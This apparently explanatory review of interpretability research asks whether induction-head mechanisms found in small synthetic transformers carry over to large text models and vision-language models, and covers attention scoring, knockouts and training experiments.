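# Testing whether mechanisms found in small synthetic transformers carry over to production vision-language models

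## Induction heads, vision-language models and what it means for a finding to carry over

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Many of these models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A model shown photographs of two objects labeled with invented names may give the right name when a third photograph shows one of those objects again. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned during training. With in-weight learning, the model instead answers from associations stored in its weights during training, regardless of the examples in the prompt.

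Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computation inside a trained network. Released models are large and hard to take apart, so researchers often train small transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) on artificial data, find the parts that do a task, and then look for those parts in a model that people use. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, did this for in-context learning with images. They started with their own two-layer transformers and then studied Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model of roughly three billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen Team. They looked in the larger model for the induction circuit, a copying mechanism that other researchers had described in small text models in 2021.

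### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds to the vector at each position in two steps. Attention heads first move information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the vector at any depth as the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling. This running sum is called the residual stream.

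An attention head computes three smaller vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it compares the query at t with the keys at t and all earlier positions, and turns the results into attention weights that add up to one. It then averages the values with those weights and adds the result, after one more linear map, to the vector at t:

A(t,s) = softmax over s of q(t)·k(s)/√d

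addition at t = W · Σ A(t,s) v(s)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and W is the final map. The queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and the values determine what information it takes from them.

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes. The first is doing a specific task from a handful of worked examples. The second, broader sense is that a model's predictions improve the further it is into a text. Olsson and colleagues measured the second, while tests on vision-language models nearly always measure the first, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

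### One induction example, token by token

If the pattern in the four tokens "lamp river stone lamp" repeats, the next token is "river". This is usually written A B … A, predict B.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the current position. Position 2 then holds "river, preceded by lamp", position 3 holds "stone, preceded by river", and position 4 holds "lamp, preceded by stone".

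In a later layer, an induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, "lamp". Its keys come from the "preceded by" marks. Only position 2 carries the mark "preceded by lamp", so the head puts most of its attention there. The value it retrieves is that position's token, "river", which raises the probability of "river" as the next word.

Neither step uses what a lamp or a river is, so the circuit works just as well on nonsense. This is why Olsson and colleagues distinguish it from a memorised table of common word pairs. But the induction head depends completely on the marks left by previous-token heads. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) removed the two previous-token heads from a 127-million-parameter language model, and the attention score of one of its induction heads fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

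The circuit needs two layers because B and the second A initially share no information, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Position 2 holds "river" and position 4 holds "lamp", so a query built from "lamp" has nothing to match at position 2 until another head has recorded there that the previous token was "lamp". Heads in the same layer read the same input, so that head must be in an earlier layer.

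A single layer would have to be very large to solve the induction heads task on long sequences. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that for a sequence of n tokens, the product of the number of heads, the vector width and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and the precision need only grow like log n.

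The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice holds k bits, Bob holds an index i, and after one message from Alice, Bob must name her i-th bit. Bob cannot do this reliably if the message is shorter than k bits. The proof places Alice's bits in a sequence with a spacer token before each one. Bob makes the spacer before bit i a question mark, and the sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct induction answer is bit i. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, and Alice's contribution to that average can be summarized in a few numbers per head. If a small one-layer transformer solved the task, Alice could send those numbers using fewer than k bits, which is impossible.

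### Scoring heads on a repeated random sequence

The standard way to find induction heads is to feed the model a sequence of random tokens twice. Random tokens contain no familiar phrases, so the model can predict the second copy only from the first. For each token in the second copy, the experimenter records the head's attention from that token to the one that followed it in the first copy. The average is the head's induction score. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small, defines the score this way and pairs it with a previous-token score, the average attention from each position to the one before.

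Suppose the random sequence is p q r s, so that the model reads p q r s p q r s. The attention weights here are invented:

| Token in the second copy | Token after its first occurrence | Weight, head X | Weight, head Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (position 5) | q (position 2) | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| q (position 6) | r (position 3) | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| r (position 7) | s (position 4) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| s (position 8) | p (position 5) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
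| Average | | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Head X is an induction head by any usual cutoff. Head Y might place 0.90 of its attention on the previous position, which would make it a previous-token head. The circuit can't work without such a head, even though it would get a very low score on this measure.

A head that attended equally to every token it could see would score 0.16 here (the average of 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8), so short sequences inflate every head's score. Real tests use longer ones. Fittschen and colleagues used 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, which puts chance at about 0.008. An untrained model scored 0.006. They counted a head as an induction head above 0.3 and as a previous-token head above 0.5, though these cutoffs are conventions.

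The formula is also a convention, and it varies between studies. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers on prompts of the form "A 0 B 1 A", where the right answer is 0. They measure induction strength as the final token's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. Huang and colleagues average the final token's attention over the positions right after examples of the matching class, and subtract nothing. A head that gives each of the two labels 0.45 would score zero by the first formula and 0.45 by the second, although it does nothing to pick the right label. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines its "prefix matching score" as attention from the second A to the first A. By that measure, an ideal induction head would score close to zero, because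 it attends to the token after the first A. Comparing raw scores across papers is therefore a bad idea unless the formulas match.

### Why attention is not enough, and what a knockout adds

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends to the right token and whose output makes that token more likely. A high induction score shows only the first property. *Interpretability in the Wild* checked the second by comparing each head's output with the vector for the token that came next, and found that some heads made that token less likely.

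A head can also attend strongly to a position but read almost nothing from it, because the value vector there is close to zero. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) reports that the head with the highest induction score in GPT-2 small attends mostly to the start-of-text token during the first pass through a random sequence. There is no earlier occurrence to find yet, but the attention weights must still add up to one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the size of the value vector at that position.

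Researchers test whether a head matters by removing it. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can run the model with that head's term set to zero and measure how far performance falls. This method, called knockout or ablation, tests the head's causal effect, while an attention score only describes a pattern, but ablation results can also be misleading.

Redundancy can hide what a head is able to do. Singh and colleagues trained a transformer with eight heads in its second layer, and it solved its task 99.99% of the time. Removing any one of those heads had almost no effect, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When they removed all the second-layer heads except the strongest, the model still reached 98%. The strongest head and the weaker ones could therefore compensate for each other's removal. Removing a single head tests whether it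 is necessary, while keeping it and removing the rest tests whether it is sufficient, and the two results can differ sharply.

The opposite error is to attribute damage to the loss of a particular head when removing any head would have caused it. Experimenters can check for this with a random-head control, in which they remove an equal number of randomly chosen heads and compare the damage. Fittschen and colleagues give a clear example, though they re-randomised weights before a second round of training instead of zeroing heads at run time. Their model kept an advantage from earlier training on English even after they reset its vocabulary-specific parts. Re-randomising the six previous-token and induction heads left 59% of that advantage, while re-randomising six random heads from the same layers left 97%.

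The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing part. When Fittschen and colleagues zeroed the output of the first layer's MLP, a previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced that output with its average, the same vector at every position, the head scored 1.00. Zeroing alone could not have shown that the head needed nothing from the MLP except a constant signal.

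### How a vision-language model takes in an image

The common design has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each into a vector. A projector converts those vectors to the width the language model expects. The language backbone, a pretrained text model, then reads image vectors and word vectors in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL as placing the patch vectors in the language model's context like any other token embeddings.

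The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that resizes each side of an image to a multiple of 28 pixels and cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The projector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches and 256 tokens.

Other models arrive at similar numbers by different routes:

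- Gemma 3, Google's open model, turns an 896-by-896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).
- In the tests in *CoVeR* (2026), one image took 729 tokens in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 391 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 300 in Qwen3-VL-8B.
- *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compares the projectors themselves. LLaVA's keeps one token per patch, while Idefics2 uses an attention module that squeezes any image into a fixed-size representation.

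The newer Qwen3-VL departs from the plan in one respect, feeding features from several depths of the image encoder into several layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Visual information therefore no longer enters only at the language model's input.

In a synthetic testbed, an image is usually one token. Singh and colleagues used real pictures of handwritten characters, but a frozen image network reduced each picture to a single vector before passing it to the transformer. Huang and colleagues used a single artificial vector for each "image", and their whole prompt of eight examples plus a query is 26 tokens long. One modest-sized photograph in Qwen2.5-VL takes up ten times as many tokens.

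The induction circuit described above has no obvious way to handle this. Its first step marks a token with the identity of the single token before it. If a label follows a photograph, the token before the label is a formatting marker or one small square from the picture's corner, and neither identifies what the photograph shows. The model must either gather the content of several hundred tokens into a place where the marking step can reach it or make the match in some other way, a problem that does not arise in the testbed.

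Even "the token before" is less clear inside an image. Qwen2.5-VL numbers text tokens in a single running order but gives image tokens a row and a column. The previous-token heads that Fittschen and colleagues analyzed use the position encoding to locate the previous token, and removing the encoding's fastest-varying components lowered one head's score from 0.99 to 0.08. They warn that the mechanism may not work under a different encoding, so it still needs to be tested with a two-dimensional one.

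### Why researchers use small models at all

Despite these gaps, researchers start with toy models mainly because they can control the training data. In a web-scale corpus, the number of distinct categories, how often an item recurs within one passage, and how rare the rare items are all vary together. In a synthetic dataset, the experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed.

Small models also let researchers observe the whole of training and repeat it. Fittschen and colleagues trained their 127-million-parameter model in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so they could repeat every configuration with three random seeds. The Qwen Team trained Qwen2.5-VL on about four trillion tokens, and nobody outside the team is going to repeat that run with one property of the data changed.

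Small models also allow interventions that are infeasible in large ones. Singh and colleagues trained a model with all but one second-layer head held at zero, repeated this for each head, and found that every head could learn the task alone, though more slowly. Muşat and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training their stripped-down two-layer model moves its weights in only 19 directions. Three of those were enough to build an induction head. No one has a comparably complete account of a production model.

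### Five things that "carries over" can mean

Huang and colleagues write that their mechanistic claims "transfer to production scale", but in their limitations section they call this transfer "a qualitative bridge rather than a fully verified one". Both statements can be true because "transfer" covers at least five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- The same attention pattern exists. Some heads in the large model score high on an induction measure. This is the cheapest claim to test and the least surprising, since the backbone is a text model and Olsson and colleagues had found such heads in text models of many sizes.

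- The same heads do the work. This makes sense between a vision-language model and its own backbone, where head 11 of layer 19 is literally the same component before and after the image training. It makes no sense between a testbed and Qwen. When Fittschen and colleagues trained one randomly initialised network three times, changing only the vocabulary parts and the order of the data, the three runs had no induction head in common. Across separately trained models, only the kind of head can match.

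- The model needs those heads. Knockouts test this, and they test it properly only with a random-head control and some check for redundancy. A head can show a perfect induction pattern on random tokens and contribute nothing to naming a photograph.

- The heads change in the same way during training. In the testbed this might mean that previous-token heads stay fixed while induction heads sharpen. Checking it takes snapshots of the large model as it trains, or a fresh round of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) as a stand-in. A change in attention is also weak evidence of importance. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four text models and found that the layers whose attention shifted most were not the ones holding most of the components that drove performance.

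- The same properties of the data produce them. If a testbed learns in context only when its training data contain many categories, the corresponding claim about Qwen is that it learns in context because its own training data were varied in that way. Finding the heads, knocking them out or watching them change in the finished model cannot establish this. It would take training comparable models on different data.

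## Induction heads in text models, from two layers to billions of parameters

The first attempt to extend an induction-head finding from small models to large ones used text-only models. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic worked out how the induction circuit operates in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. A year later, Olsson and colleagues at the same company proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times.

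Their evidence got weaker as the models got bigger, and they graded it themselves:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

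The causal evidence came from small models, where removing induction heads at run time greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the argument rested mostly on timing. Every model with more than one layer went through a short phase early in training when induction heads formed, predictions late in a text improved sharply, and the training loss showed a visible bump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture in ways that changed when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed too. Their measurements also changed smoothly from small models to large ones, which they argued made a shared mechanism the simplest explanation. But other components may form during the same phase, and a smooth trend is also compatible with induction heads contributing a smaller share of in-context learning as models grow.

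### What the loss at token 500 measures

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Olsson and colleagues scored in-context learning by comparing the average loss at the 500th token of a text with the average loss at the 50th. Later papers usually arrange the subtraction so that higher is better:

token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

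Suppose, for illustration, that a model's average loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500. The difference is 0.4, and e^0.4 is about 1.5, so the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Token 500 is near the end of a 512-token text, and by token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear. Other positions led to the same conclusions.

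This measure doesn't require anyone to choose a set of tasks, but it lumps together every way in which earlier text can help, including plain repetition. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) examined 41.7 billion tokens of ordinary training text and found that 31.7% of them completed a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same context. An induction head can predict such tokens by copying. In an ordinary one-billion-parameter model, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had described. The jump disappeared when Şahin and colleagues calculated the difference only from tokens that copying could not predict.

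To measure few-shot accuracy, an experimenter writes a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and checks whether the model continues with "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. At the final colon, an induction head that copies literally would attend to what followed the earlier colons, which would raise the probability of "Athens" and "Beijing". This may help the rest of the model predict a capital city, but it doesn't supply the right one. A model could therefore be excellent at copying and have a large token-loss difference while failing at this task.

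### A second kind of head

In 2023 and 2024, Roee Hendel's and Eric Todd's research groups described a different mechanism, in which a model condenses the task shown by a prompt's examples into a single vector. Adding this vector while the model processes a prompt without examples can make it do the task. The vector is called a function vector, and the heads whose outputs carry it are called function-vector heads.

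*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in twelve text models: seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four versions of GPT-2 (117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). The smallest model has 48 attention heads, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200.

They measured induction with the repeated-sequence test, averaging over 1,000 random sequences of 50 tokens and dividing by each head's total attention, so scores fall between 0 and 1.

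The function-vector score of a head a takes more work, because it comes from an intervention:

1. Run the model on 100 correct prompts for a task, each with ten examples, and record the head's average output, ā.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt might pair Greece with Beijing and China with Athens. The examples no longer show how inputs and answers go together.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt p̃, replace the head's output with ā, and see how much the probability of the correct answer y rises.

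S_FV(a) = f(p̃ with a set to ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

If the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.16 when the head's usual output for country-and-capital prompts is inserted, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt (these numbers are also invented).

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven of the twelve models had no head in both groups, and the others had an overlap of 5 to 15%. This is weaker evidence of separation in the small models, where 2% is a single head out of 48 or about three out of 144. In most models, the typical function-vector head also ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Knocking out the best induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector behavior too.

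### Knockouts that spare the other kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt measured the effect of knockouts on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the function-vector scores, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task data. Setting outputs to zero or replacing them with another head's output gave similar results.

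They first removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind, including heads that ranked high on both lists. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads lowered it even more. As they removed more heads, the accuracy curves for induction and function-vector heads converged, as one would expect if the two lists increasingly overlapped.

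They then repeated the experiment with an exclusion rule. When removing induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads and removed the next induction heads on the list instead. When removing function-vector heads, they spared the top 2% of induction heads. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially.

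This is likely because the exclusion rule changed which heads the induction knockout removed. The damage in the first experiment came mostly from heads that did both jobs. Once the rule protected those heads, the knockout removed heads that mainly copy tokens, and copying contributes little when the answer isn't in the prompt. Many of the tasks are of this kind. Yin and Steinhardt took 37 of their tasks from a collection from which Şahin and colleagues later took 26 tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt.

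The order reversed for the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although this gap shrank as the models grew. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be right about the token-loss difference without having explained few-shot learning.

It is less clear why the gap in few-shot accuracy widens with size. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, knocking out either kind of head had a similar effect. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function-vector heads do a more complex computation, which replaces simple induction once a model has learned it. Training snapshots of the Pythia models fit this idea. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them as their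 function-vector scores rose, while no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

Yet function-vector scores did not rise consistently with model size. The Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, which have unusually wide heads for their size, scored highest, and Llama 2 scored low. So stronger function-vector heads in larger models don't fully explain the trend. Part of it may come from the procedure, since the exclusion rule protects one head in the smallest model and about twenty in the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

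Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether the snapshots show these heads continuing to do induction while adding a second function, which would lower their induction scores by dividing their attention. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which they take as evidence against this explanation. Their preferred explanation is also incomplete, since some function-vector heads never had high induction scores during training.

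The comparison also gives function-vector heads an initial advantage, although using separate tasks for scoring and testing prevents direct leakage. The function-vector score selects heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, and the test also measures few-shot accuracy. The induction score selects heads by where they attend in random text.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the procedure on three new models of the three-billion-parameter class, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary transformer, another started with four layers and grew by duplicating its own layers during training, and the third ran one block of layers twice on every pass. In all three, as Yin and Steinhardt had found, function-vector knockouts hurt few-shot performance more than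 induction knockouts did, while induction knockouts hurt the token-loss difference more.

But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, on both measures, when enough heads were removed. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing induction heads kept increasing with position in the text, and it eventually exceeded the damage from losing function-vector heads in those two models but not in the ordinary transformer. The models had about the same depth and were trained on the same data, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on induction heads.

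A knockout can also change little because the removed heads have opposing effects that cancel out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models on two rule-learning tasks and found that some push toward the correct answer and others push away from it. Removing only the heads that push away raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

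In one of these combinations, with the 410-million-parameter model, removing the helpful heads lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25, removing the harmful ones raised them by 0.29, and removing both left them almost unchanged. Wang selected the candidates differently from Yin and Steinhardt, so the two lists of heads may not match. Still, the result means that function-vector heads do not all push the model toward the correct answer. A set of induction heads with no more effect than random heads could also contain contributions that cancel out.

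### Tasks that fail without induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in two larger models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They knocked out the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores, again by substituting average outputs. As a control, they knocked out the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

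Most of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks use made-up labels. In the repetition task, the model sees four-letter sequences labeled "Foo" if they alternate two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random, and has to label a new sequence. In the word-pair tasks, a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". For the two-label version, they left out near-identical examples so that the model had to match categories and could not just copy a label. If the question was "mango shark", for instance, no example had "mango" followed by another animal.

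These are some of the accuracies, in percent. Guessing gives 50 with two labels and 25 with four.

| Model and task (number of examples) | All heads | 1% induction removed | 1% random removed | 3% induction removed | 3% random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition (10) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels (10) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
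| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels (20) | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition (10) | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels (20) | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B lowered its score on the repetition task most of the way to chance. The second row shows that the result can depend heavily on how many heads are removed. With 1% of heads removed, the model in that row still scored 96.2, and a researcher who stopped there could have concluded that induction heads hardly mattered for the task.

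Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced performance nearly as much as removing the heads, with repetition accuracy falling to 65.3 at the 1% level. In InternLM2-20B, it often reduced performance more. This is good evidence that the loss comes from what the heads attend to and not from some unrelated function. However, the blocked positions included the labels, and a function-vector head may also need to attend to the labels to identify the task.

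The effect also appeared in ordinary classification tasks, where Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B had to say whether a sentence was subjective, knocking out the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores removed 63.8% of that improvement, while knocking out random heads removed 11.8%. One dataset, on hate speech, didn't show the difference.

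### How far the choice of metric explains the disagreement

Yin and Steinhardt say their results differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of metric. This explains the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss difference, but not the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

In both papers, removing the top induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. The results differ only with the exclusion rule. Crosbie and Shutova did not apply this rule, so some of the heads they removed may have been function-vector heads with high induction scores.

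The tasks differ as well. With made-up labels, the correct answer is always one of a few words in the prompt, and the model can't know from training what "Foo" means. Finding a similar example and copying its label would solve the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports consistent results from knockouts on synthetic token sequences that a model can predict only from regularities earlier in the sequence. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a three-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.

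So shared heads and different tasks both remain plausible explanations, and both may be right. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments while protecting the top function-vector heads would help distinguish them, but neither paper does this. If accuracy still collapsed, the kind of task would be the better explanation.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Both sides of this dispute find induction heads by their behavior on random tokens. But real words often span several tokens, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) presents evidence that models with about seven or eight billion parameters have separate heads for copying whole words. It calls these concept induction heads, as opposed to the token induction heads of earlier work.

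To find heads that copy whole words, the experimenters use words such as "waxwing", which a model might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They put the word after a string of random tokens, then repeat the random tokens and the first piece, "w". They take one head's output from just before the second "w" and insert it at the same place in a prompt whose first half is different. If the head carries only the next token, it can help the model predict "w". If the probability of "ax" also rises, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Whole-word heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, while token induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy.

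Knockouts in Llama-2-7B separated the two routes clearly. Without its token induction heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. Without its concept induction heads, it could copy nonsense but could no longer translate or give synonyms. It could copy English words in either case, since either route is enough. When the experimenters removed 32 token induction heads and had the model copy a sentence, it paraphrased it instead. Llama-3-8B, after the same treatment, rewrote a short Python loop as a more compact equivalent. The separation was less clean in Pythia-6.9B, and weaker for single-token words.

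Concept induction heads also overlap with function-vector heads. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score, but the two scores were only weakly correlated across all heads. Transplanting the outputs of concept induction heads from one translation prompt into another changed which word the model translated, while transplanting the outputs of function-vector heads changed the target language.

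The repeated-sequence test uses random tokens, which have no meaning to copy, so it detects the token route but can miss the concept route. This matters for images because two photographs of the same object rarely match token for token. Copying a label after recognizing the object seems closer to the concept route, but this is a guess because the experiments involved only text.

### From copying an example to combining rules

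Knockouts on a finished model provide little evidence of how its use of the prompt developed. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which copying gives a different answer from following the prompt's rules, and tracked performance on it throughout training.

A prompt defines an ending for each of four properties in an invented language. Suppose "big" adds -or, "small" adds -il, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt also shows three of the four possible combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and then asks for the fourth with a new word: "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the closest example will say "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities of these two answers:

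P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(correct answer)]

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at or below 0.30, and three fell between. A model's size did not determine which group it fell into. Pythia-12B scored 0.80, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh of the parameters, scored 0.09. Every Pythia model in the comparison tended to copy, and Pythia models make up more than half of Yin and Steinhardt's sample. Qwen2.5-3B, a text model from the same family as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 0.10 and ranked the correct answer first of four on 83% of prompts.

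For the training history, Yang and colleagues relied most on OLMo-2-7B, for which many snapshots are available. At each snapshot, they stopped the model's final position from attending to either the misleading ending in the closest example ("-um") or the requested property in the question ("many"), and checked which block changed the answer more. They also fitted curves to estimate when each ability passed a set level:

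| OLMo-2-7B can … | Training tokens, in billions |
|---|---|
| begin its answer with the right invented word (85% of the time) | 11 |
| add the right ending for the first property alone (70%) | 76 |
| write a combination that the prompt has already shown (50%) | 224 |
| add the right ending for the second property alone (70%) | 338 |
| be influenced more by the requested property than by the closest example | between 336 and 630 |
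| pick the missing combination from four options above chance (25%) | 1,464 |
| write the missing combination without options (15%) | 3,586 |

For roughly a trillion tokens, the question influenced the answer more than the misleading example did, but the model still couldn't reliably choose the right combination. Tracking accuracy alone would have shown no change during that time. Two other series of models, OLMo-3 and Comma, met all the criteria for this order, but it isn't universal. When Yang and colleagues replaced the invented words with short codes, OLMo-2-7B learned to produce the missing combination at around 131 billion tokens, well before it reliably reproduced the combinations it had been shown. When they fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on the task, accuracy rose with or before the change in influence.

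Suppressing copying did not produce the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues switched off the five heads in a model that pushed hardest toward the copied answer, the balance between the two answers shifted, but the models that preferred copying still preferred it. They also trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty that nearly eliminated ten such heads' attention to the misleading ending, but the model never wrote the missing combination. Training on examples of the task did work. When synthetic documents that define endings and then ask about them made up 3% of the training data for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero after 50 million tokens, and it wrote the correct form 56% of the time.

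Yang and colleagues chose these heads for their effect on the copied answer rather than their induction score, so the results are about copying in general and only indirectly about the induction circuit. The results still count against the idea that a model composes by default when nothing makes it copy.

### A true account of a small model can be a partial account of a large one

These results are consistent with what the Anthropic researchers found in two-layer models. Larger models also have induction heads, which they need to copy nonsense and which improve their predictions late in a text. Induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, as measured by the token-loss difference, but in models with billions of parameters they are one mechanism among several, and their importance depends on the task.

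More careful study of the small models would not have revealed this. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that even 70 million parameters may be too few for function-vector heads to develop. If so, a two-layer model doesn't contain the competing mechanism, and even a complete and correct account of that model would omit it. Yin and Steinhardt got their result by comparing induction heads with a specific alternative and leaving intact the heads that belonged to both groups. Comparing induction heads with random heads would not have revealed the competing mechanism, even in a large model.

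The text results also suggest what to expect from a vision-language model. If the prompt gives invented names to objects in photographs and then asks for one of those names, the answer is in the prompt and can't come from training. This resembles Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, so ablating induction heads should substantially reduce performance. If the examples instead show a rule, such as naming the capital of the country whose flag is in the picture, the answer is usually absent from the prompt, and function-vector heads would be the first to check.

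## Training experiments in which induction scores and in-context learning come apart

Researchers often treat a high induction score as a mechanistic signature, a measurable internal pattern that suggests a mechanism is present. They can test this by intervening in training. If the score is a good guide, pushing a model to form stronger induction heads should make it better at learning from its prompt, and keeping a model from showing the induction pattern should make it worse at copying, but neither effect has appeared consistently.

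In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads in text models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short copying exercises into ordinary training text.

### Mixing copy snippets into the training data

Each exercise, or snippet, is a span of 20 random tokens, a space, and then the same 20 tokens in one of two orders. Sabry and Belz trained four versions of each model:

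- Induction: the span repeats in the same order, as in A B C D E, A B C D E.
- Anti-induction: the span repeats backward, as in A B C D E, E D C B A.
- Balanced: a coin flip decides the order of each snippet.
- Natural-only: the model sees no snippets.

Before each natural text, the training program inserts a snippet with probability

m(t) = 0.5 · (1 − t/T)

where t is the number of natural tokens so far and T is the total budget. The probability starts at one half, falls to a quarter midway and reaches zero at the end. Induction heads usually form only after the training loss has leveled off for the first time, and Sabry and Belz put most of the snippets early to help trigger that change. They phased the snippets out slowly to avoid an abrupt change in the data.

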